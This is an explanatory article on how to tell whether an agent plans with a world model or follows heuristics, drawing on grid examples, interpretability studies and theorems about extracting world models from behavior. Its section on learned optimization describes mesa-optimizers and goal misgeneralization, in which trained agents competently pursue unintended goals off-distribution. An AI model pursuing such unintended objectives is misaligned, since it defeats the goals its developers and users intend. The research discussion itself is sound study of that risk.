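# Telling apart world-model-based and heuristic implementations of the same behavior

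## How different mechanisms can produce the same behavior

An artificial agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a chess program or a simulated robot in a maze. Its *policy* is the mapping from what it has observed to the action it takes. Two agents can take the same action in every training situation but compute it differently. One may track the state of its world and predict where each available action would lead, while the other may apply learned rules or look up a stored response. Researchers usually say that the predicting agent has a *world model* and that the rule-following agent relies on *heuristics*, though people use "world model" in several senses and often misunderstand each other as a result. The difference between the agents matters most when circumstances change. It is also hard to detect, because most modern agents are neural networks, whose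 computations are learned in training rather than designed by a programmer.

### A grid with nine cells

An agent starts at the bottom left of an open three-by-three grid, and its goal is at the top right. Each move takes it one cell up, down, left or right. Here are three ways to control it.

- An action table has nine entries, one for each cell: "up" for the six cells below the top row, "right" for the top-left and top-middle cells, and "stop" for the goal.
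- A rule does the same job in one line: go up to the top row, then right to the last column.
- A search stores a map of which cells adjoin which, along with the location of the goal. At every step it finds the shortest routes from the current cell and takes the first move of one of them, preferring "up" when routes tie.

From any cell below the top row, at least one shortest route begins with "up", so the search goes up. Along the top row, only "right" brings the goal closer. The table, the rule and the search therefore choose the same action in all nine cells. They are *behaviorally equivalent* on the open grid, so no one can tell them apart by their moves there, however many are recorded.

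If the top-middle cell is now blocked, the table and the rule both send the agent to the top-left corner and then push it right, into the obstacle, until the trial ends. The search succeeds if something updates its map. Its first move is still "up", but from the middle-left cell the agent turns right, crosses the center, and reaches the goal through the middle-right cell, again in four moves. If the map is stale, the search keeps computing the old route, and the agent gets stuck in the same corner as it does with the table. Even with an updated map, the search gives a different move from the table in only three of the eight open cells (middle left, top left and center). The opening move is the same, so a tester who looked only at that move would not notice a difference.

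If we then remove the obstacle and move the goal to the bottom right, a search that uses the new location reaches it in two moves. A search that still stores the old goal goes to the top right and stops there, as do the table and the rule. The search with the old goal behaves differently from all the others only when the obstacle is present and the goal has moved. It then goes around the obstacle to the top right, where the goal used to be.

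| Mechanism | Top-middle cell blocked | Goal moved to bottom right | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action table, or "up, then right" | Stuck at top left | Goes to top right | Stuck at top left |
| Search, old map, old goal | Stuck at top left | Goes to top right | Stuck at top left |
| Search, updated map, old goal | Reaches goal in four moves | Goes to top right | Detours to top right |
| Search, updated map, updated goal | Reaches goal in four moves | Reaches goal in two moves | Reaches goal in two moves |

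### Networks that solve one task in different ways

Anyone can read the grid agents' code, but a neural network is harder to read. It performs a long calculation in stages, called *layers*. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using stored coefficients (the *weights*), applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular input are the network's *activations*. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well over a large collection of situations. The *training distribution* is how often each situation occurs in that collection, and a situation that was unlikely to occur in training is *off-distribution*. A network trained on the open grid would earn the same score whether it learned to implement the table or the search.

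This happens in trained networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. The networks typically placed the 59 numbers around a circle. One design then added the two angles, much as a clock hand moves from ten to one when three hours pass. A slightly different design averaged the two points and found which slice of the circle contained the midpoint. When two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the center, where all the slices meet, so the score that the averaging network gives to the correct answer depends on how far apart the inputs are. On a scale where 0 means that this distance fully determines the score and 1 means that it is irrelevant, the averaging network measured 0.17 and the angle-adding network 0.85.

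It is debatable how deep that difference goes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines one of the averaging networks and finds that it follows the same abstract scheme as the angle-adding ones. Each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and the groups together single out one. Whether two mechanisms differ therefore always depends on the level of description. At the level that matters for telling world models from heuristics, mechanisms differ in whether the computation contains predicted results of actions and whether the choice depends on them. At that level, the nine-entry table and the one-line rule are the same kind of mechanism, even though the table takes more storage.

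Machine learning models often behave alike in training but differently elsewhere. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a method that deliberately trains several models to perform similarly on familiar data but behave differently off-distribution. The number of such models one can find indicates how poorly the training data determine a solution. Knowing that an agent has some kind of world model does not remove this ambiguity. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two contradictory internal models that fit the same observations but lead to different decisions after an intervention on the environment.

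### Three senses of having a world model

An agent has a *state representation* if its internal activity encodes the current state of the world. It has a *transition model* if it stores how likely each next state is given the current state and action, usually written $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. It *plans* if it forms candidate action sequences, evaluates their predicted consequences and uses those evaluations to choose what to do.

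All the grid agents represent the state at least minimally, since each receives the current cell as input, but only the search agent has a transition model. We could easily build a fourth agent that stores the complete map and correctly reports where any move would lead, but still takes its moves from the action table. Its predictions would not affect its actions, so if we blocked the top-middle cell and corrected its map, it would still get stuck at the top left.

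Papers differ on which parts of this they call a "world model". Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, limit the term to state representation and leave the effects of actions to future work. Their formal conditions concern what a simple function can read from a network's activations, so perfect performance is not enough to meet them. They point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it seems unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, define a world model as something that predicts the next state from a state and an action, and leave choosing actions to the agent. They also separate one-step prediction from the ability to chain predictions into long sequences that stay consistent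 with how the environment works, which a model that predicts single steps well can lack.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on the term and describes a similar split between models for understanding the present situation and models for predicting future ones. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. A compact internal state may be excellent for control but produce poor images, while a video generator may produce realistic futures but lose track of hidden objects or of what an action would change. Evidence for a world model in one sense is therefore weak evidence for a world model in another. For example, *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers a transition model from an agent's policy, which is a different result from finding a state representation in the agent's activations.

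Some systems are designed with separate parts for predicting outcomes and evaluating them. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses PlaNet, an agent from 2018, as an example. PlaNet learns a model that estimates the current state from past observations and actions, a transition model, and a reward model that estimates how much reward a state brings. To act, it generates many action sequences, predicts a trajectory for each with the transition model, totals the predicted reward, and refines its proposals toward the better sequences. An investigator can tell from PlaNet's design that it plans, but it is harder to tell whether a network plans when nobody built such parts into it.

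### The training method does not settle the mechanism

Reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, has two broad forms. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the model-based form as learning or using a predictive model of the environment for planning or for improving the policy. The model-free form learns a policy, or estimates of future reward, directly from experience, without explicitly building such a model. We cannot infer from the form of training alone whether the resulting agent is a planner or a bundle of heuristics.

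Model-based training can produce an agent that does no planning when it acts. A developer can train a policy inside a learned simulator and then deploy the policy alone. As Zhu explains, the policy's parameters already hold the results of the optimization, so the agent selects actions directly. *World Models* (2026) describes the contrast with planning at the time of action as a trade-off between computing in advance and deliberating on demand. In the grid example, a planner could produce the action table by running the shortest-path search once from each cell and recording the nine answers. The map could then be discarded, and an agent would only need to look up its next action in the table.

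Conversely, a network trained only on rewards might come to represent outcomes and plans in its weights and activations. Ngo and colleagues call how far this happens an important open question and cite some evidence that the components of planning can appear. For instance, agents with purely model-free training in a simple car-racing environment learned to predict the results of their actions as a by-product. Predicting results is the second of the abilities distinguished above, but it does not by itself show that the agents used those predictions to choose their actions.

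### Between a rule and a planner

Many real agents fall somewhere between the action table and the full search. A common kind stores *action values*, which estimate how well things will go after each action in each state. In the grid, a move's value could be minus the number of moves needed to reach the goal, starting with that move. At the top left, "right" then scores −2 and "down" scores −4, so the agent goes right. These scores are more than a bare rule because they summarize consequences, but they do not record which cell comes next. If someone blocks the top-middle cell, the −2 becomes wrong. The agent has no map from which to recompute it, so it will keep running into the obstacle until further learning lowers the score.

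*Partial models* are another intermediate case. Suppose the search has correct map entries only for the five cells on its usual route. It plans correctly on the open grid, but it cannot find a path when the top-middle cell is blocked, because the detour runs through the center and middle-right cells, which are missing from its map.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has a subtler kind of partial model. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), the model predicts only what is relevant to planning, mainly rewards, values and likely moves, and its internal states can take any form that supports those predictions, so they need not correspond to a board or a screen. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained MuZero agents on two small control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards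 the learned model predicted for various policies with those the policies would actually earn. The predictions got worse as a policy departed further from the behavior that had generated the training data. The partial map of the grid is similarly unreliable away from the usual route.

MuZero copes because heuristics guide its search. As it explores possible futures, it picks the next move $a$ to examine from an internal state $z$ by maximizing

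$$Q(z,a) + c \cdot \pi(a \mid z) \cdot \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(z,b)}}{1 + N(z,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the move's estimated value so far, $N$ counts how often the search has tried the move, $c$ sets the balance, and $\pi$ is the probability that a learned policy gives the move without any search. The search therefore tries the moves that the policy favors early, and He and colleagues found that this keeps it among actions for which the model is more accurate. They suspect that the model may help mainly by giving the network better representations, since its ability to improve on the existing policy is rather limited. Their agents scored substantially better with search than without it, but some of that gain may come from the value estimates and not from the model. So even when a system plans because its designers built in a search, it takes experiments to determine how much of its skill comes from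 planning.

### Learned optimization and two ways to fail

The difference between mechanisms particularly interests researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure, not its behavior. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a design that works was done by the person who designed it. Of the grid agents, only the one that searches is an optimizer.

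Training is also an optimizer, because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that itself optimizes, Hubinger and colleagues call that network a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word for "below"). Programmers write the *base objective*, which is what training rewards. The network's own search aims at a *mesa-objective*, which nobody writes down, since training just keeps whatever scored well.

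Why would training produce a search instead of a pile of rules? Their main reason is diversity. Suppose an environment has $N$ variants, each needing an entirely different policy, and training can do a total amount $P$ of optimization. Building an internal search that contributes $x$ in each variant uses up $f(x)$ of that total, and training must spread the remainder across all the variants. The amount that each variant receives is

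$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $P$ is 100 and that building a search uses 40 of it but adds 5 to each variant. With two variants, tuning alone gives each one 50, while building the search gives each one only 35. With a hundred variants, tuning alone gives each one 1, and building the search gives each one 5.6. Building the search gives more once there are more than eight variants.

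"Risks from Learned Optimization" presents this as a toy model, and its weakest assumption is that every variant needs a completely different policy. One line covers all nine cells of the open grid because the cells have so much in common, and trained networks may find many similar simplifications. The paper also notes that simple rules are enough for perfect tic-tac-toe, that a model which learns each output separately can never be an optimizer, and that pressure to answer quickly favors rules worked out in advance. The paper, published in 2019, offered theory but no trained example, though researchers have since claimed that a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban is a learned optimizer.

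If a mesa-optimizer arises, good performance in training does not determine its objective. Suppose a network is trained in mazes where every door is red and is rewarded for reaching a door. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will do equally well. They will behave differently in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. Hubinger and colleagues add a case in which even the details of behavior match. If a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later and nothing else lights it, an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will both press the button as often as they can.

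This is why alignment researchers distinguish two failures off-distribution. An agent may lose its competence, like the table pushing against the obstacle, or it may keep its competence and pursue an unintended goal, like the search that detours to the old corner. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider the second failure potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. Ngo and colleagues observe that if a planner's reward model is biased, improving its transition model can make matters worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively. In the grid, for example, when the cell is blocked and the goal has moved, the old-goal search gets stuck while its map is out of date, but reaches the wrong corner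 once the map is correct.

Heuristics tend to fail by losing competence and planners by pursuing the wrong goal, but each can also fail the other way. When only the goal moves, the heuristic "up, then right" still travels competently to what is now the wrong corner. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent that still ran mazes to the top-right corner after they had moved its reward elsewhere, and that behavior doesn't show that it planned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the phenomenon by behavior and capability, without requiring the system to represent a goal internally. Planners lose competence when their models are wrong, as the stale map shows and as MuZero's errors on unfamiliar policies suggest. Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent objectives that worry them.

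One agent can also fail in both ways. Shah and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert guide. When they turned its visual input upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skillfully followed the new guide past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. The two failures are harder to tell apart in real settings, where *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) notes that a wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability too. Total reward is also a poor guide, because when the goal is at the bottom right, an agent standing in the top-right corner and an agent stuck against the obstacle both earn nothing.

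## What can be inferred from behavior alone

The action table and the search behaved differently only when someone blocked a cell or moved the goal. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that no range of tests, however wide, is guaranteed to expose a table in this way. He was disputing the idea that conversational intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That idea descends from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine for a fixed time and tries to tell which is which.

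### A table that can hold a conversation

If the test lasts an hour, people can type only a finite number of different exchanges, so in principle a very large team could list every exchange in which one party's replies make sense. Block's machine stores this list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a listed exchange that begins with it and types the second line. When the judge answers, the machine finds an exchange that begins with those three lines and types the fourth, and so on. Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every clever reply beforehand. He compares it with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other.

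The argument also applies to robots. A robot's sensors can deliver only finitely many distinguishable readings in a finite time, so programmers could in principle prepare a response to every possible sequence of readings.

If a test has a maximum length and a finite number of distinguishable inputs, then for any agent whose responses depend only on those inputs, some lookup table responds identically to every sequence the test allows, including those the tester never tries. So even a complete account of how an agent would respond does not logically imply that the agent predicts anything. The argument does not show that any actual agent is a lookup table, or that behavior is no evidence about mechanism.

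The maximum length of the conversation matters because a finite table eventually runs out of entries. Block replies that people have a limit too, since few could keep up a conversation for ninety years. He points out that anyone who says people would go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired is describing their internal mechanisms, and so is no longer judging by behavior alone.

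McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes that the table would be unintelligent. He argues that it could be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program, since automatic rules could convert the program into a table without anyone thinking up replies. We should then grant the table whatever mental states we grant the original program. But the conversion changes what happens when the agent acts. In the grid example, the action table doesn't compare routes at every step as the search does, however much intelligence went into filling it.

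### How much the size of the table matters

Block considered the objection that his machine is impossibly large. He took an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical twenty-word English sentences, guessed that $10^{15}$ of them are meaningful, and allowed a hundred sentences per hour. This gives $10^{1500}$ possible hour-long exchanges, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because his opponents were making a claim about what intelligence is.

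Someone studying a real network has a different interest, namely what could fit inside it. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculates how long a conversation a physically possible table could sustain. If a store of radius $r$ holds $\alpha r^3$ bits, and speech carries $\beta$ bits per second, the limit is

$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}.$$

Shieber generously assumes a store as large as the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about $10^{-35}$ meters on a side). At 200 words per minute and five bits per word, the table can cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. A universe ten times older would add only about half a second, because each further second of talk multiplies the number of possible conversations by roughly 100,000. If signals have to cross the store in time to produce an answer, the limit falls to about 27 seconds.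 A store one mile in radius, with a terabit in each cubic centimeter, can cover less than six seconds.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Shieber accepts that passing the Turing test does not logically entail intelligence, but argues that no real machine could talk sensibly for an hour by exhaustive lookup.

The same reasoning applies to agents that navigate. A table covering every position, goal and pattern of blocked cells on the three-by-three grid needs at most 9 × 9 × 512 = 41,472 entries, few enough to store easily. On a ten-by-ten grid the count is about $10^{34}$, while the search program hardly changes. An agent that handled arbitrary obstacles on the larger grid would have to compress the answers somehow.

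A system too small to store the full table could compress its entries without using a transition model. The rule "up, then right" compresses nine entries into one line without predicting the result of any move. Block suggested a hybrid machine with a modest number of stored conversations and a bag of tricks, such as picking out key words and turning the judge's remarks back into questions. A bag of heuristics is much harder to rule out by size than a table because its rules can overlap and share storage, and nobody has a general formula for how many situations a given number of rules can cover.

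### From good control to a model

The best-known argument for inferring a model from successful behavior rests on the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem technically states only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. This is much weaker than the common reading, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, because the function can be trivial. For example, an agent that always presses "up" is a deterministic function of its position on the grid, so it would count as a model in this sense even though its output carries no information about the grid.

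*General agents contain world models* is an attempt to improve on this by requiring a model that predicts what happens next. In the paper's setting, the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with probability $P_{ss'}(a)$, and these probabilities never change. The agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other by some sequence of actions.

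The agent also receives a goal from a large family. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a sequence of simple goals, or a set of alternative sequences of which the agent must complete at least one. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. An agent has *failure rate* $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of depth at most $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance that any agent could have. With $\delta = 0$ the agent is optimal, and with $\delta = 0.5$ it succeeds at least half as often as an optimal agent.

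According to the theorem, an observer who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the transition probabilities. The observer does this by offering bets in the form of either-or goals. Suppose the center of the grid is slippery, so that "up" works there only 70% of the time, and the observer wants to find this figure. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can move left first, then try "up" from the center ten times and have at most $k$ tries work, or it can move right first, then try "up" from the center ten times and have more than $k$ work. The agent's first move shows which outcome it bet on. The observer repeats the question for each value of $k$.

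| $k$ | Chance that at most $k$ tries work | Chance that more than $k$ work | Perfect agent bets on | Agent with $\delta = 0.5$ may bet on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than $k$ | more than $k$ |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | more than $k$ | either |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | at most $k$ | either |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most $k$ | at most $k$ |

A perfect agent switches sides at $k = 7$, which gives an estimate of 0.7 when divided by the ten tries. The agent with $\delta = 0.5$ can choose the wrong bet when the two chances are close, but it cannot take a bet whose chance is less than half that of the alternative. Its first bet on "at most $k$" therefore comes at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

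Each try adds two steps to the goal, one for getting to the center and pressing "up" and one for the result, and the opening move adds another. Ten tries thus make a goal of depth 21. In general, if $P$ is the true probability of the transition, the estimate is off by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5 and goals of depth 51, which allow 25 tries, a perfect agent gives an error of at most $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.10$. With $\delta = 0.5$, the bound rises to $\sqrt{0.5/25}$, or about 0.14. Even with $\delta = 0.9$, the bound is 0.10 again if the agent maintains that rate up to depth 501. An agent's behavior on long goals can therefore be used to learn a lot about the environment, even when the agent fails at most of them.

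The bound is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has probability 0.001, the estimate obtained from a perfect agent at depth 51 can be off by up to about 0.006, six times the probability itself. Agents can be competent in this sense while having no information about unlikely outcomes.

The guarantee also depends on the agent's competence, which an observer cannot establish from the bets alone. An agent that always moves left first, whatever the goal, yields an estimate of zero for every transition. To know that the estimates are accurate, the observer needs an independent reason to think the agent is good at these goals.

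### Testing the method on a planner

*General agents contain world models* tests a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state has at most five possible results. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.066 when the goals had a maximum depth of 10 and 0.031 when the maximum depth was 600. For agents with 500 steps, deeper goals reduced the error only from 0.171 to 0.155.

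All of these agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption that $\delta$ is below 1 for every goal. The average error still shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that meet the assumption. This is encouraging for using the method on real agents, which are also likely to fail badly at a few things.

But the experiment provides little evidence about hidden models, because the agents were model-based. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used those estimates to calculate its bets. The extraction method used only the agents' choices and recovered roughly what the experimenters had built in. The error at 500 steps probably persisted because the agent's own estimates were poor, and more precise questions could only recover those estimates more precisely. A test on agents from model-free training would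 have been more informative about what such training produces.

### Agents that need only the next step

The same paper proves that some competent agents need no transition model. A goal is *myopic* if the agent must achieve it immediately after its first action. To be optimal at every myopic goal, an agent needs to store only which action is most likely to land in the target set, for each state and each set of target states, without storing the probabilities.

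Such a policy reveals no transition probabilities. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so any set of choices is compatible with any value of a given transition probability from 0 to 1. An observer who knows that the agent is optimal can learn some comparisons, for instance that "up" is at least as likely as "left" to reach the cell above. These comparisons are enough to act well one step at a time, but they are not a transition model.

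The main theorem applies only to agents that accept many different goals with several steps each. A chess network has one fixed goal, and nobody can give it another, such as betting on whether a move will lead to a certain position more than seven times in ten. The theorem therefore does not imply that a strong chess network has a transition model, though it may have one.

### Information contained in a policy and information used

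The theorem does not establish how an agent that meets its conditions chooses actions. *General agents contain world models* says that learning such an agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model, but its limitations section says that the proof does not show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else.

An environment the size of the experimental one has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 tries per bet, $k$ can take 26 values, so a table of 52,000 opening moves covers every bet that the proof requires up to depth 51. After the opening move, the agent only has to return to the right state and repeat the right action, and 400 more entries can store a move toward each state from every other. If all these entries are correct, the agent has a failure rate of zero on every goal that the proof uses, and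 the observer can recover all 2,000 probabilities from it within the error bound. Yet the agent only looks up an opening move and then directions, and never predicts a next state.

The table does contain information about the effects of actions, in the places where its opening moves switch from one side of the bet to the other. That information had to come from somewhere, which in a trained network would be the training process. So the theorem shows that the information is present, but not whether the agent uses it as a set of predictions. It also does not test for state representation, because it assumes that the agent sees the state. A table covering every possible goal of depth 51 would be far too large to build, but the theorem sets no limit on size, so such a table satisfies it too.

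This affects how we should read two of the paper's broader conclusions. The first is that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. The theorem supports this, at least for this kind of environment and goal, if it means that no agent can be general without information about its environment's dynamics. The theorem does not show that model-free training must fail, or that an agent that succeeds must plan. The second conclusion is that the activations of any such agent must encode a world model, since its policy is a function of its activations. In the table example, this holds only across all the bets together. Each bet uses one entry, which records one comparison, so an investigator who looked at the agent's activity during one bet might find nothing resembling a transition model, even though the policy as a whole determines one.

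The method works without access to the agent's internals, and it does not require training a separate classifier that might itself supply knowledge the agent lacks. The paper also objects that intervention tests risk circular reasoning. But extraction from behavior can miss knowledge that inspecting the internals would find. If an agent has an accurate model but plans badly with it, its choices will be poor and the recovered probabilities may be wrong.

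### Random choices and hidden states

The original proof assumes that the agent never randomizes and always sees the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

Randomness weakens the result but does not destroy it. The observer now looks at which opening move is more probable, and the failure rate has to be below one half. At one half, an agent could flip a fair coin on every bet and reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. With $m$ tries per bet, it is

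$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{m}L} + \frac{2L}{3m} + \frac{1}{m}, \qquad L = \ln\frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-2\delta}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, 25 tries and $\delta = 0$, this is about 0.18, compared with 0.10 for an agent that does not randomize. With $\delta = 0.4$, it is about 0.28, compared with 0.13.

The same bound holds when states are hidden, even if they all look identical to the agent and it can never tell where it is. This is because the goals have no deadline. After its opening move, an agent can wander at random, and it will eventually visit the right state and take the right action as many times as the goal requires. Its success therefore depends only on the opening move. The agent in the example above could discard its 400 directions, keep the 52,000 opening moves and still be optimal, so it would satisfy a theorem about world models without keeping track of the world at all.

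Cifuentes notes the oddity that an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has, because the goals refer to the true states. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing everywhere would not need to know any transition probabilities. A penalty for taking too long might also make the result false. The extension is mathematically stronger than the original, but it is weaker evidence that an agent understands its environment in the ordinary sense.

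Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that do not randomize. The original bets combine a huge number of sequences, because seven of ten tries can work in many different orders. Each new bet combines only two, such as getting a result three times in a row or missing it eight times in a row. By varying these two numbers, an observer can estimate the probability with an error that shrinks in proportion to $\log n / n$, for failure rates below one half. This beats the original rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for an imperfect agent, though the original method already achieves $1/n$ for a perfect one. The number of goals at which the agent must be competent also falls from doubly to singly exponential in the depth, which makes the assumption of generality easier to believe.

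### Adapting to a changed environment

A test can vary the environment as well as the goal. Richens and Everitt study an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis. Someone may then change the environment by fixing one of its variables, shifting it, or picking at random among several such changes with chosen probabilities. The agent is told what the change was but gets no further training. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects.

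Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent decides optimally after every change of this kind, its decisions determine which variables cause which, and with what probabilities, among all the variables that affect its success. The only exceptions are environments with very finely tuned probabilities. In the proof, an observer again looks for switches, varying the proportions in which the changes occur until the best decision flips, and calculates the probabilities from that point. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly wrong and some weak causal links may be missing. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions after any of these changes.

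Adapting to changed environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ always change together because $X$ influences $Y$ within each time step. An agent that can predict the pair can plan for any goal, even if it doesn't know which one drives the other. But if someone forces $X$ to a new value, the agent has to know whether $Y$ will follow. Blocking a cell is therefore a stronger test than moving the goal, and an agent that adapts to a moved goal may still fail when a cell is blocked.

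This theorem applies only when the agent's decision does not alter the part of the environment that determines its success. This excludes the grid, chess and nearly every other task in which an agent acts repeatedly, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. They too claim only informational equivalence. The agent learns what has changed, so a table could have a separate set of entries for each change. On the three-by-three grid, 512 action tables, one for each pattern of blocked cells, would adapt to obstacles as well as the search does.

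A table of this kind can explain how an agent adjusts to a change only if its entries already cover that change. It is a poor explanation when training gave the agent no reason to prepare for the change and the agent adjusts before it has had time to relearn. Psychologists try to create these conditions when they test how animals and people choose.

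## Behavioral tests that change the reward or the route

In a *revaluation test*, an experimenter lets an agent learn a task, changes one reward or one route, and then observes the agent's next choice. The agent learns about the change somewhere other than the place where it has to choose, so it cannot discover by trial and error that its old choice no longer leads to reward. If it chooses differently anyway, it has connected the change to its old choice. It can do this in several ways, not all of which involve predicting the next state.

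### One choice and two changes

Suppose that from a starting point S, action A leads to X, where the reward is 10, and action B leads to Y, where the reward is 1. The trial then ends. Three trained agents all take A and multiply a reward one step away by a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, but they differ in what they have stored.

The *action-value agent* stores only two values, 9 for A and 0.9 for B. The *planner* stores a full transition model, in which A leads to X and B leads to Y, along with the reward at each place. It recalculates the 9 and the 0.9 every time it chooses.

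The *successor agent* stores a *successor representation*, a way of calculating values that *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits to Peter Dayan. For each state, it records how often the agent expects to visit every state from then on, with later visits counting for less. Let $T$ hold the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent behaves as usual, and let $R$ list the rewards. The value of a state is the reward there, plus the discounted reward one step later, two steps later and so on. *Reward Bases* shows how to separate the rewards from the rest of this sum:

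$$V = R + \gamma TR + \gamma^2 T^2R + \cdots = (I + \gamma T + \gamma^2 T^2 + \cdots)R = MR.$$

The bracket is a geometric series, so $M = (I - \gamma T)^{-1}$. The successor agent stores $M$ and $R$ but not $T$. We can let it compare actions by giving $M$ one row for "A, chosen at S" and another for "B, chosen at S". The row for A contains 0.9 discounted visits to X and none to Y, so A is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 9.

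The experimenter now removes the reward from X and places each agent there, where it finds the reward gone. After testing the agents at S, the experimenter restores the reward and changes the routes so that A leads to Y and B leads to X. The agents learn about this change by watching from a distance while someone else takes each route. They never take A or B themselves between learning about a change and being tested on it.

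| Agent | Reward at X removed | Rewards restored, routes swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Action-value agent | A = 9, B = 0.9; takes A (wrong) | A = 9, B = 0.9; takes A (wrong) |
| Successor agent | A = 0, B = 0.9; takes B (right) | A = 9, B = 0.9; takes A (wrong) |
| Planner | A = 0, B = 0.9; takes B (right) | A = 0.9, B = 9; takes B (right) |

The action-value agent fails both times because, as in the grid, its scores change only with further experience. The successor agent copes with the missing reward by multiplying its old $M$ by the new $R$. It fails when the routes swap because it revises a row of $M$ only after making the corresponding move itself. If it goes from state $s$ to state $s'$, the revision is

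$$M(s,\cdot) \leftarrow M(s,\cdot) + \alpha\,[\,\mathbf{1}_s + \gamma M(s',\cdot) - M(s,\cdot)\,],$$

where $\mathbf{1}_s$ counts the present visit and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Of the two changes, then, only the swapped routes separate the successor agent from the planner.

The successor agent does have information about transitions. Rearranging the formula for $M$ gives $T = (I - M^{-1})/\gamma$, so anyone who knew all of $M$ could calculate where the agent's usual moves lead. But the agent never does this calculation, so the information is present without being used as one-step predictions, as with the table of bets in the previous section.

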